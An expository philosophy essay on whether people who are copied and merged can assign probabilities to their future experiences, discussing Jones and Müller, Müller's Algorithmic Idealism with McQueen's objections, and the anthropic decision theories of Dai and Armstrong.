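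One could imagine a theory in which a bit elsewhere in the world determined which copy really continued Freya's life, so that the other was mistaken about its past. Jones and Müller accept this possibility but say such a theory would go beyond classical mechanics. They claim only that *c* is missing from classical physics as it stands, and leave open whether a future theory could include it.

This is also why outside observers can't check any figure Freya chooses. After a thousand runs of the coin experiment, they would have about 500 reports of blue and 500 of green, but after a thousand runs of the copying experiment, they would have exactly a thousand of each, whatever her true probability of seeing green was.

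Freya's colleague Wigner could go through the device many times and keep a record. There would then be many Wigners with different records, like the 1,024 Ruths, and someone would have to decide whose record to trust. Applying Elga's principle in effect means averaging over all of them, but doing so requires an extra assumption that no record can confirm. In Freya's case the erasure removes even the private evidence, because the woman who leaves the laboratory remembers neither colour, so she can't say whether her prediction came true.

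### Restriction A

Jones and Müller call the general problem Restriction A. It applies to a theory that, for some experiments, gives no joint probability distribution for what all the people involved will observe. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of their observations, so one can calculate each person's own probabilities from it.

When only one person is involved, Restriction A means that the theory gives her no probability for what she will see, as when Freya wonders about the colour. When there are two or more, each may have a probability, but these probabilities do not fit into one distribution, as happened when Freya and Wigner used Elga's principle and disagreed about a single coin.

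Restriction A does not arise merely because two people hold different beliefs. If Wigner has seen a die and Freya has not, they will assign different probabilities to a six, but one distribution still covers everything that both can observe. Jones and Müller argue that if a theory correctly predicts everything outsiders can measure, Restriction A can arise only where no outsider can record all the observations. Otherwise an outsider could repeat the experiment, collect the statistics and show that the theory failed to predict them.

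The name Wigner comes from Eugene Wigner, a physicist who in 1961 imagined a friend making a quantum measurement inside a closed laboratory. In some later versions, Wigner can reverse the friend's measurement and then make another that is incompatible with it. Jones and Müller argue that no joint distribution then covers both their observations. But the friend can still use the Born rule to assign probabilities to the outcomes of the first measurement. Freya is worse off in the copying experiment, because classical physics gives her no probability even for her own observation.

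A denier can accept all of this. Jones and Müller imagine a follower of Parfit who says the variable is missing because there is no lasting entity for it to describe, but they add that this follower should still think it reasonable for Freya to look for probabilities. Parfit held that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, and people who expect ordinary survival reasonably want to know what is likely to happen to them. Greaves would answer that Freya already knows what each successor will see, and that she may want to know how much to care about each of them, which need not be a probability.

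Lewis's followers would say that Freya doesn't know which of two overlapping people she is. They could then leave her question to philosophers and let physicists study which people exist. Jones and Müller see a difficulty with this division of labour, because on some many-worlds accounts quantum probabilities express the same kind of ignorance, and physicists do have something to say about those probabilities.

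In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) tells a story that makes Freya's question harder to dismiss. In 2048, a dying patient has paid a company to scan his brain after his death and run it in a simulated world. He asks his doctor whether he will really wake up there. The doctor, a former physicist, laughs and calls it a non-question, because the patient already knows that there is a human being now and that a computer will run a simulation later.

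The company could not settle the matter by running the procedure on many people. The simulated patients would all say they had just woken up from their deathbeds, but they would say the same if the original patients had died and new people had started up with their memories. Müller objects that the doctor's answer leaves the patient without guidance when he needs it. This is a reason to want an answer, but it doesn't show that there is one. A man may badly want to know whether his late wife would have liked the new carpet, even though there may be no fact about it.

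### A chance for every next state

Müller's own view, Algorithmic Idealism, opposes the denial that there is a fact about what one will experience next. It treats "What will happen to me next?" as a basic question and attempts to answer it with a law. McQueen and Müller (2026) set out its two postulates in *Realism about the external world*.

A "self state" is a pattern that contains everything true of a person at one moment, including memories she is not thinking about. Many functionalists would say that a person is a pattern in a particular brain in a particular place. Algorithmic Idealism leaves out the brain and the place. It holds that a person is just the pattern, and that the physical world emerges from the way such patterns follow one another.

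According to the second postulate, if you are in one self state now, you will be in another next, and which one is a matter of chance. The chance of each state is the probability that an ideal method of prediction would assign to it, given a complete description of the present state. This chance doesn't depend on what anybody believes, so it is objective, but it is also private, because the world contains no record of which transition "really" took place.

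In the only detailed version so far, known as the bit model, a self state is a finite string of 0s and 1s, and each step adds one more bit to the end. If the present string is *x*, the chance that the next bit will be *b* is

P(*b* given *x*) = P(*xb*) / P(*x*),

where *xb* is the string *x* followed by *b*.

P stands for algorithmic probability. If we choose a program for a general-purpose computer by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the algorithmic probability of a string is roughly the chance that the computer's output begins with that string. (The exact definition includes a correction for programs that stop producing output.) A particular 20-bit program has about one chance in a million of coming up, and a particular 40-bit program about one in a trillion. Strings that a short program can produce are therefore much more probable than strings that need a long one.

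Suppose *x* consists of "01" repeated five hundred times. A short program can produce this, and if it keeps running, its next bit is 0. A program whose next bit is 1 would need extra instructions to break the pattern at that point, so 0 is much more likely. Nobody has to run any of these programs, because the computer appears only in the definition of the probabilities.

The figures depend on which computer we imagine, but they differ by at most a constant factor, which matters less as the strings get longer. Freya therefore can't get an exact probability from the model, only the rule of thumb that simpler continuations of her present state are more likely.

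Müller has proved a theorem that connects this with ordinary life. If a computer could calculate a world's chances, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates what would happen to you in that world, then with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ your private chances will in the long run come to match the ones that world would give you. You should therefore expect to find yourself in what looks like a fairly simple world with regular laws. We do find ourselves in such a world, and Müller counts this as evidence for his theory. But anyone who believes in an external physical world with simple laws expects the same thing, so the evidence hardly favours his explanation over theirs.

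### What the formula implies for copying and merging

If neither colour has any connection with Freya's past, the blue and green continuations are about equally simple, so each has a chance of about one half. This is close to the result the indifference principle gives. But if she had woken up in a blue room every morning of her life, the formula would give blue a higher chance, even though the device makes one copy of each kind.

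The number of copies doesn't appear in the formula. A trillion identical winners are a trillion physical representations of one self state. In their account of the theory, McQueen and Müller compare asking which one you are to asking whether the number five is really the number of fingers on your left hand or your right.

Ruth's memories suggest a world in which a lottery ticket like hers wins once in a billion draws, so induction from them should give a win roughly that chance. Neither the operator's machines nor the 40 lights that gave each winner a slightly different experience can increase it. In the bit model, the chances of the two possible next strings always add up to the chance of the string they extend. A trillion patterns of lights therefore share the chance of winning, much as quantum branches share the weight of the branch they came from. Unlike the rule for sharing weight among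 copied programs, this rule doesn't depend on the order in which the operator made the copies or on which machines they run on.

The bit model can't describe some mergers, because it assumes that nobody forgets anything. Strings only grow, so each self state has exactly one possible predecessor. Merging identical winners causes no trouble, because they are all in the same self state and the merger doesn't change it. But when the experimenters erase the colours, a Freya who remembers blue and a Freya who remembers green both become a Freya who remembers neither, and that state would need two predecessors. The published model therefore can't describe the end of Jones and Müller's first experiment, or the moment when Ruth's winners forget the lights. McQueen and Müller call the assumption a simplification and say work on a better model is in progress.

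Under the theory's second postulate there is always a next state. Müller concludes, as many people will find hard to accept, that shutting down a simulation does not in general end the lives of the people in it. On that view, deleting a spare copy of Ruth would not harm her, but it is also unclear how deleting her only copy would harm her.

Supporters have moderated some of their claims. The revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) concedes that the original treated proposed solutions as established results and drew conclusions about personal identity that do not follow from the postulates. It now describes the theory as an active research programme.

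### McQueen's objections and Müller's replies

The July 2026 paper is an adversarial collaboration, in which a critic and a defender of a theory work together to find out where they disagree. The critic is the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes in an external physical world. His main objection is that Müller has not said what the probabilities are probabilities *of*. If there is a chance that "you" will move from one self state to another, something must make that move, and McQueen argues that neither available account of that thing works.

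Suppose that selves exist in addition to self states and jump from one state to the next, like souls moving between bodies. If a surgeon divides a brain and both halves live on, the formula gives the self a chance of about one half of jumping into each resulting person. Whichever person it did not enter would be empty, though nobody could tell which one that was. If your sister's self made the improbable jump into the state of a disintegrating Boltzmann brain while you were talking to her, the conversation would continue as before, but it would be unclear who, if anyone, was answering you.

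Selves might instead be just series of connected states, as Parfit thought. McQueen replies that Parfit could say which states belong together because they occur in a physical world, where one leads to the next through space and time. The strings in Müller's model have no location. There is a string for reading the next sentence of this page, another for reading the last one again, and another for throwing the page away, and all of them exist equally. Joining each state to its most probable continuation would not settle which states belong together, because nothing improbable could then happen to anybody, and a person who divides has two equally probable continuations.

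Müller answers that the theory needs only self states, not selves. He imagines that someone copies Alice, shows the copies different things, copies each of them again, and continues for *n* rounds. All 2ⁿ people at the end are conscious, and the original Alice has some chance of finding herself in each person's state. He compares this with quantum theory, which physicists use with great success although they still disagree about what its probabilities mean.

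Some of the 2ⁿ people will have seen such unlikely things that they reject the theory. Müller replies that you are very unlikely to end up as one of them, just as a lottery winner's surprise doesn't refute probability theory. This reply won't persuade someone who denies that Alice ends up as one of these people *rather than* another. The comparison with quantum theory is also weaker than Müller needs. Physicists can tolerate an unclear notion of probability because they can repeat a measurement and count the results, but nobody can do that for Alice. The paper acknowledges this difference, and Müller agrees that he has to explain the probabilities more fully.

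McQueen's other objection concerns Boltzmann brains. Müller claims that you should not expect to dissolve into hot radiation, however many such brains there are, because dissolving would be a very complicated continuation of your orderly memories. But self states include more than conscious memories. In one of Müller's own examples, the nervous system of an insect crawling towards the edge of a table contains information about the edge even if the insect is unaware of it. McQueen suggests that a Boltzmann brain's state might likewise contain traces of the chaos around it, which would make dissolving a predictable next step.

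Müller replies that the insect's nervous system carries information about the table because the two have interacted in an orderly world. A Boltzmann brain forms by chance, and in the vast majority of cases its state has almost no connection with its surroundings. Nothing in the brain, conscious or not, would then make the radiation predictable. This seems a good answer to the objection as McQueen put it, provided one already accepts that simplicity, not the number of brains, determines what one should expect.

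Müller concedes that the objection exposes a gap in the theory. The chances depend on the whole self state, but a person has access to only part of her own. Freya's string might contain some unconscious trace that makes blue much more likely than green. She would then have an objective chance of seeing blue but could not work it out, and the theory does not yet include a rule for what she should believe instead.

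## How to choose when one can be copied and merged

Ruth may have to decide what to pay for a ticket that wins if she sees red, even if nobody can tell her how likely that is. Some writers on copying therefore advise her to ask which policy is best, given all the instances that will follow it, instead of asking "What will I experience?" A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation one might face. Greaves similarly replaced Ruth's uncertainty with degrees of caring, but only for choices Ruth makes before the copying. A policy also covers the choices of instances that have already woken and don't know which one they are.

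### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory works in this way. In simplified form, it has four steps:

1. List the possible policies.
2. For each policy, work out what would happen in every possible world if all the instances in a given situation did what the policy prescribes.
3. Decide how good each of these complete outcomes is, and multiply its value by the probability its world had before anyone woke up or saw anything.
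4. Follow the policy with the highest total.

The theory is "updateless" because an instance keeps using the original probabilities after she wakes. What she sees can still affect what she does, because her policy can specify different actions for different observations. Someone who plans to take an umbrella if the sky is grey behaves just like someone who sees a grey sky, becomes more confident of rain and then takes an umbrella. The two methods can lead to different actions when several instances are in the same situation, because one policy then determines what all of them do.

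Dai points out in a comment on *The Anthropic Trilemma* that the theory uses neither anticipation nor credences about which instance one is. But Ruth still has to say how good each outcome is, including outcomes that differ in their number of instances. Dai accepts that the theory moves the difficulty from probability to value.

### One coin and several prices

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a decision theory for puzzles about copies in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017). He argues that a newly woken Sleeping Beauty's choices depend on how much she cares about the other instances of herself, and that once we know this, we can work out what she should do without settling whether her credence in heads should be 1/2 or 1/3.

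Suppose the operator halts Ruth, wipes her old machine and tosses a fair coin. The operator then starts her on two new machines if the coin lands tails, or on only one of them, chosen at random, if it lands heads. Each instance wakes with the camera off and can pay £*x* for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. Two identical instances will make the same choice, so after tails either both buy or neither does.

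If Ruth cares about the total that her instances gain, she expects before the toss that buying will gain them 2(1 − *x*) after tails and lose *x* after heads. The expected gain is ½[2(1 − *x*) − *x*] = 1 − 3*x*/2, so she should want her instances to buy at any price below £2/3, or about 67p.

If she cares about the average, the second buyer after tails makes no difference. The expected gain is 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x*, or 1/2 − *x*, so the highest price worth paying is 50p.

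Armstrong finds that the price for a selfish instance depends on what selfishness means. If the instance on the first machine cares only about whoever runs on that machine, she gains 1 − *x* after tails, which has a chance of 1/2. She loses *x* if the coin lands heads and the operator starts the first machine, which has a chance of 1/4. In the remaining quarter of cases, the other machine runs, and nothing happens to anyone she cares about. Her expected gain is (1 − *x*)/2 − *x*/4, which is positive below 67p. If she instead thinks that after heads the only Ruth in existence is *her*, whichever machine she is on, the loss after heads has a chance of 1/2, and her limit falls to 50p.

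| What Ruth cares about | Highest price for the coupon | Credence in tails that would give the same price |
|---|---|---|
| The total gain of all instances | 67p | 2/3 |
| The average gain of the instances | 50p | 1/2 |
| Only the instance on her own machine | 67p | 2/3 |
| Herself, counting a sole instance as herself on any machine | 50p | 1/2 |

An instance devoted to a cause, such as a charity that will receive all the winnings, also pays up to 67p, because the charity profits twice if the coin lands tails.

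Armstrong derives these prices from three principles. The first is that a person can commit her later selves to a decision, unless they won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. This is enough for a Ruth who cares about the total or the average, because her instances will want what she wants. The second is that the history of a problem doesn't matter, so the same prices hold for two people created from nothing, with no earlier Ruth to plan for them. Selfish instances want different things, so Ruth's plans can't bind them. For them Armstrong needs the third principle, that the right choice is the same in any two problems with the same possible joint decisions and payoffs. He admits that some decision theorists will object, because one instance's purchase doesn't cause the other's.

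When instances differ slightly, they can't rely on making the same choice. In Armstrong's full theory, they look for a "self-confirming linking", a claim about how their decisions are related that becomes true if both believe it. Suppose both instances are collecting for the same charity, and each has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon 5p more because it likes the colour. They can still rely on deciding alike at prices below 67p or above 72p. Armstrong does not claim the theory is complete, because instances with different aims would also need a fair way to divide what they gain by cooperating.

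The prices also clarify a problem with the self-sampling assumption, namely that Ruth's credence depends on which outsiders she includes in her reference class. Suppose she cares about the average over her own instances and eight other people. A purchase then raises that average by 2(1 − *x*)/10 after tails and lowers it by *x*/9 after heads, so she should pay up to about 64p. Self-sampling gives tails a probability of 0.64 when the reference class includes the same eight people. On this reading, the arbitrary choice of a reference class becomes a choice about whom to care about, which people are used to making.

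Armstrong treats the presumptuous philosopher problem similarly. Suppose a larger universe would contain a trillion trillion copies of the philosopher and a smaller one would contain only him. If he cares about the total winnings of all his copies, he should bet on the larger universe at enormous odds, because all the copies would win together. If he cares only about himself, in the sense that gave the price of 50p, he should bet at even odds. Neither bet requires him to claim that he knows the result of the physicists' experiment.

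A critic could say that this doesn't answer the physicists' question, which was how big the universe is. Armstrong would reply that the usual tests of a credence have no single result here. For example, whether a credence of 1/2 in heads is accurate depends on whether one counts experiments or wakings.

### The chocolate-bar lottery

Armstrong had applied the same approach to the lottery in a series of forum posts. In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011), he replaces questions about anticipation with questions such as whether he would give up a chocolate bar now so that a copy could have two later. His ticket has one chance in a million of winning. If it wins, a trillion copies of him experience the win before being reduced to one again. He assumes that two bars are always exactly twice as good as one.

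He begins with his intuitions, to see where they lead. Before the copying, he wants his future copies to be as well off as possible on average, because a hundred copies enjoying the same thing seem no better than one. Once he is a copy, he wants chocolate for himself, even if the other copies lose out. If a merger is about to happen, he cares about the resulting instance as much as about himself. He sets his credences by self-indication, which weights each outcome by the number of instances who might be him.

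Before the draw, he refuses to give up a bar so that the merged winner can have two. His chance of winning is one in a million, so he would lose one bar and gain an average of 0.000002 bars. He also refuses to give it up so that every winning copy can have two, because the average across a trillion copies with two bars each is still two. (In the post, the copies receive the bars if he *loses*, but its arithmetic requires a win.) By this test, he does not expect the procedure to make him a winner.

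After the draw and any copying, each instance wakes without knowing the result. Somebody offers every instance two bars if he has won, in exchange for one bar now. The weight of winning is 10⁻⁶ × 10¹² = 1,000,000, and the weight of losing is almost exactly 1. The probability of having won is therefore 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 99.9999%. The expected gain is 2 × 0.999999 − 1 = 0.999998 bars, so he accepts.

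Armstrong gives the expected gain as 1999/1001, or about two bars, but this does not follow from these odds. That figure would fit a billion-to-one lottery, where winning has a weight of 1,000, if the winners received two bars without giving one up: (1,000 × 2 − 1)/1,001 = 1999/1001. The correction halves the gain but doesn't change his decision.

Finally, the winners learn that they have won. Each would give up a bar so that the merged winner gets two, because he counts the merged winner as himself and so gains a bar overall. If all trillion winners make this trade, the merged winner has to receive two bars for each bar they give up; otherwise they would be giving up a trillion bars for two.

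The middle offer causes the trouble. Before the draw, Armstrong expects that accepting it will lose him 0.999998 of a bar, because there is one chance in a million that his copies will gain a bar each, and otherwise he will lose a bar. His copies will expect to gain the same amount, so he would pay to stop anyone from making them the offer.

A trader can exploit this without knowing the result of the draw. Before the draw, Armstrong pays the trader half a bar to cancel the offer. After the draw, each instance pays a quarter of a bar to restore it. The original offer is then back in place, and the trader has kept both fees. If Armstrong foresaw this, he could insist on an irreversible cancellation, but he would still be paying to protect himself from his own later choice.

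### Whether the reversal is only forgetting

One commenter on the post replies that such reversals are an ordinary result of losing information. Suppose Omega, an extremely reliable predictor, tells you that in an hour somebody called Beyonder will ask you for one chocolate bar and offer you five in return, to be delivered two hours later. But you are about to have a nervous breakdown. For an hour you will forget this conversation and believe you will almost certainly die within the hour, though your real chance of dying is one in a hundred million. You will therefore turn Beyonder down. Omega offers to make the trade for you if you hand over two bars now, one for Beyonder and one as a fee.

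You should agree, since you will end up three bars better off. You have paid a bar to take a choice away from your later self, but your values are not irrational. The commenter thinks that the lottery is the same, because the copies no longer know whether they will survive the merger. The commenter adds that such losses have a limit. The trade with Beyonder is worth four bars, so Omega could charge at most four for arranging it.

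The point about the limit is fair, but the comparison fails in two ways. The breakdown gives you a false belief, while Armstrong's copies are not mistaken about the chances if self-indication is right. They also haven't forgotten which copy would survive, because before the copying there was no such fact for Armstrong to know. Nor is ignorance enough to cause the reversal. Suppose that before the draw Armstrong had wanted the highest *total* for his copies. They would wake up just as ignorant, but he would expect the middle offer to gain 10⁻⁶ × 10¹² − 0.999999, or about 999,999 bars, and would be glad for them to accept it. In the original example, the reversal arises because he averages over his copies beforehand, while each of them afterwards wants chocolate for himself.

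Another commenter objects to the averaging because someone who wants the highest average should apparently buy lottery tickets and arrange to die wherever they lose. Armstrong answers that this depends on the value he gives to a world with no copies of him. He agrees that his rule does not work, but considers the money pump a worse fault than crazy advice, which one can patch. The commenter considers crazy advice worse, because people soon notice when somebody is draining their money but may not recover from following a crazy policy.

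### Adding instead of averaging

In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma II*, Armstrong looks for a rule that avoids the reversal. He makes four assumptions:

- He does not value having any particular number of copies for its own sake.
- He would never pay now to change what a copy will choose later, or the other way round.
- Each copy makes the same choices about its own pleasures as he would.
- No copy has a special status just because of which copy it is.

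He concludes that all his copies must share one set of values. In it, personal pleasures add up across copies, but his goals for the world, such as everyone having a healthy meal, do not count for more when there are more copies of him.

The argument for sharing values is that a copy who favoured himself would accept a tiny gain even if it caused an equal loss to another copy. If the gain were small enough, the original would want him to refuse, which would make this a preference reversal.

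The argument for adding value across copies, rather than averaging it, involves a choice about when to get chocolate. Suppose you can have one bar now, two in ten minutes or three in twenty. Somebody will make ten extra copies of you at ten minutes and delete them at twenty, without giving them any chocolate. If you average over the eleven instances, the two bars at ten minutes are worth only 2/11, or 0.18, so you would rather have one bar now than wait for two. But it seems absurd that copies who get nothing should make your chocolate less valuable. Adding avoids this, because the two bars are worth two whether or not the copies exist.

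A commenter replies that adding is absurd in a different case. If all eleven instances receive two bars at ten minutes, the total is 22, against three if you wait twenty minutes and get the chocolate alone. You should therefore be willing to give up 18 bars to make the copies, although they will only eat some chocolate and disappear. The commenter would reject any theory with this result and suggests that the rule might apply only once the copies are certain to exist. One could then avoid making copies, as a pacifist would refuse a pill that made him want to kill.

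Replying to other commenters, Armstrong explains that his first assumption rules out only a fondness for particular numbers, so he can still value having many happy copies. He also admits that his solution is counter-intuitive, and sees his assumptions as ideals for an artificial agent that humans can't really follow. His position will appeal to someone who accepts the duplication view and thinks that twice as much pleasure is twice as good. But he started out feeling that a hundred identical pleasures are worth only as much as one, and he gave up that feeling for the sake of consistency, without finding anything wrong with the feeling itself.

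*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma III* applies the new rule to the lottery:

| Offer | Averaging first, selfish later | Adding throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw: a bar for two to one winning copy | Refuse | Refuse |
| Before the draw: a bar for two to every winning copy | Refuse | Accept, for an average return of two million bars |
| Before the draw: a bar for two to the merged winner | Refuse | Refuse |
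| During the copying, result unknown: a bar for two if you have won | Accept | Accept |
| After learning of a win: a bar for two to the merged winner | Accept | Accept |

The choices in the last column fit together, so the trader can no longer exploit him. Armstrong then shows that three different accounts of the middle offer support the same decision:

| Rule for probability | Chance that he has won | What he gains if he has won |
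|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 99.9999% | One bar for himself |
| Self-sampling | One in a million | One bar for himself, which he values a trillion times as much |
| The ordinary chance of the draw | One in a million | A trillion bars, because all the winners choose as he does |

No experiment could tell these accounts apart. Armstrong prefers the last, partly because it is the most elegant. It also removes the strange jump in expectation, since he never thinks he has probably won, only that his choice matters far more if he has.

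Ruth can apply this to the original procedure, in which a billion-to-one ticket seemed 99.9% likely to win. If the prize is £100 million and she can spend it only after the merger, the ticket is worth about 10p on average, with or without the trillion copies. The copies add value only through what they enjoy during their ten seconds. Someone who thinks identical pleasures add up might pay a great deal for a trillion short celebrations, but they would not make her more likely to be rich next week.

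### The button

Adding requires each copy to care about the others as much as about itself, and an example from Dai shows how demanding this is. Someone copies you and labels the two instances A and B at random. A has a button. If A presses it, A is tortured. If A doesn't press it, B is tortured instead, for longer.

Say that A is tortured for one hour if she presses the button, and B for three hours if she doesn't. Before the copying, you have no reason to favour A or B, so you want A to press, because one hour of torture is better than three. After the copying, A knows that she is A. If she anticipates anything, she anticipates an hour of agony if she presses and none if she doesn't. Dai expects that a real person would not press, but argues that an ideally rational one would, because she had good reason to plan to press and has learned nothing that discredits the plan. She must therefore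 mind B's torture as much as her own.

A selfish A could reply that she has not changed her mind about any fact. She wanted to avoid her own torture before the copying, and she still does. Armstrong's principle of commitment does not bind her either, since it makes an exception for later selves with different preferences, and "my torture" now means something different to each instance. The case does establish that if, before the copying, you could wire the button to press itself, you should. It is harder to say whether A has a duty to press it by choice.

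*Are you convinced yet there is something wrong with this whole business*, a reply to Dai, considers a robot with a register, H, that goes up or down as the robot's goals succeed or fail. The robot acts to maximise the expected value of H, and copying the robot copies the register too. The reply argues that what the robot does can't depend on whether it has anticipation or thinks of itself as rational. Its designer has to specify what "the expected value of H" means when there are two registers. A will not press if the robot maximises the H in its own body, but will if it maximises the sum. A robot's designer can choose between these rules, but nobody made that choice for human beings.

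### Making copies before torture

This missing choice is why Dai does not simply recommend that people adopt updateless decision theory. It also leaves open Dai's question about whether someone who faces torture should first make copies of herself. With 99 copies who will escape, she seems to reduce her chance of experiencing the torture from certainty to one in a hundred. To decide whether she should make them, the theory needs a value for each complete outcome, and her fear does not supply one. Suppose we count the torture as −100 and an ordinary afternoon as 0:

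| What she cares about | Value with no copies | Value with 99 copies |
|---|---|---|
| The total over all instances | −100 | −100 |
| The average over all instances | −100 | −1 |
| Only the instance on her present machine | −100 | −100 |

The victim suffers just as much in every case, and only averaging makes the copies worthwhile. If an ordinary afternoon is worth +1, the copies also raise the total from −100 to −1, but she would have had the same reason to make them without the threat.

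Her wish not to be tortured is a wish about "my" future, and copying makes such wishes ambiguous. We can apply the theory only after someone has translated the wish into a ranking of outcomes. She has to say how bad it is for one of a hundred successors to suffer while the other 99 do not, and she may not be able to work that out from her fear of torture.

Dai suggests filling such gaps with whatever preference would have the most evolutionary success. But which preference succeeds depends on which part of reality one considers. In a part where lottery numbers always followed the digits of π, creatures who bet on those digits would flourish. Dai hopes that a natural way of weighting the parts of reality, perhaps by their simplicity, could resolve this. Dai would also measure success by how much of reality one controls rather than by how many copies one has. Even if this worked, it is not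 clear why a frightened person should accept the answer, since evolutionary success has often required animals to suffer.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's more basic complaint is that he can use the theory to decide what to do but not to predict what he will see next. Dai asks why this should matter to somebody who mainly wants a decision theory for building a safe AI, as long as the AI can work out what to do. Yudkowsky replies that he cares about what he sees next, so an AI that looks after him must care about it too. He does not want to translate his preferences into the theory's terms, so a method for doing so would not resolve his complaint.

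He also objects that a theory that never updates would keep giving weight to worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, even though he will never see that happen. Dai answers that an agent should update on the results of its own calculations, but not on information from outside. This answers the objection about arithmetic but doesn't address the main complaint.

Dai accepts that updateless decision theory contains no anticipation, and explains why it can't. Suppose Ruth's successor is waiting for her camera to come on. Her probability of seeing red when it does must equal her credence that she is in the red room. The theory doesn't include that credence, so it can't include the anticipation either.

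We can't tell how strongly Ruth expects anything just from how much she will bet, because the most she would pay for the tails coupon was 50p or 67p depending on whom she cared about. With an ordinary bet, we can make that inference. Someone who will pay up to 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains presumably thinks rain is about 70% likely, but this works because a bet on rain pays one person once.

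Another participant suggests that anticipation, like excitement and fear, is a part of human life that a decision theory can do without. But one commenter says that giving up the thread of subjective experience would be much like dying, and asks why anyone would want to switch. Dai probably wouldn't want to give it up either, but expects to start making crazy decisions once copying is possible unless somebody finds a better theory. Dai's tentative solution is to make one copy and have it adopt updateless decision theory before it starts running. The copy would get most of the money and protect the original, who would live an ordinary life with a single future.
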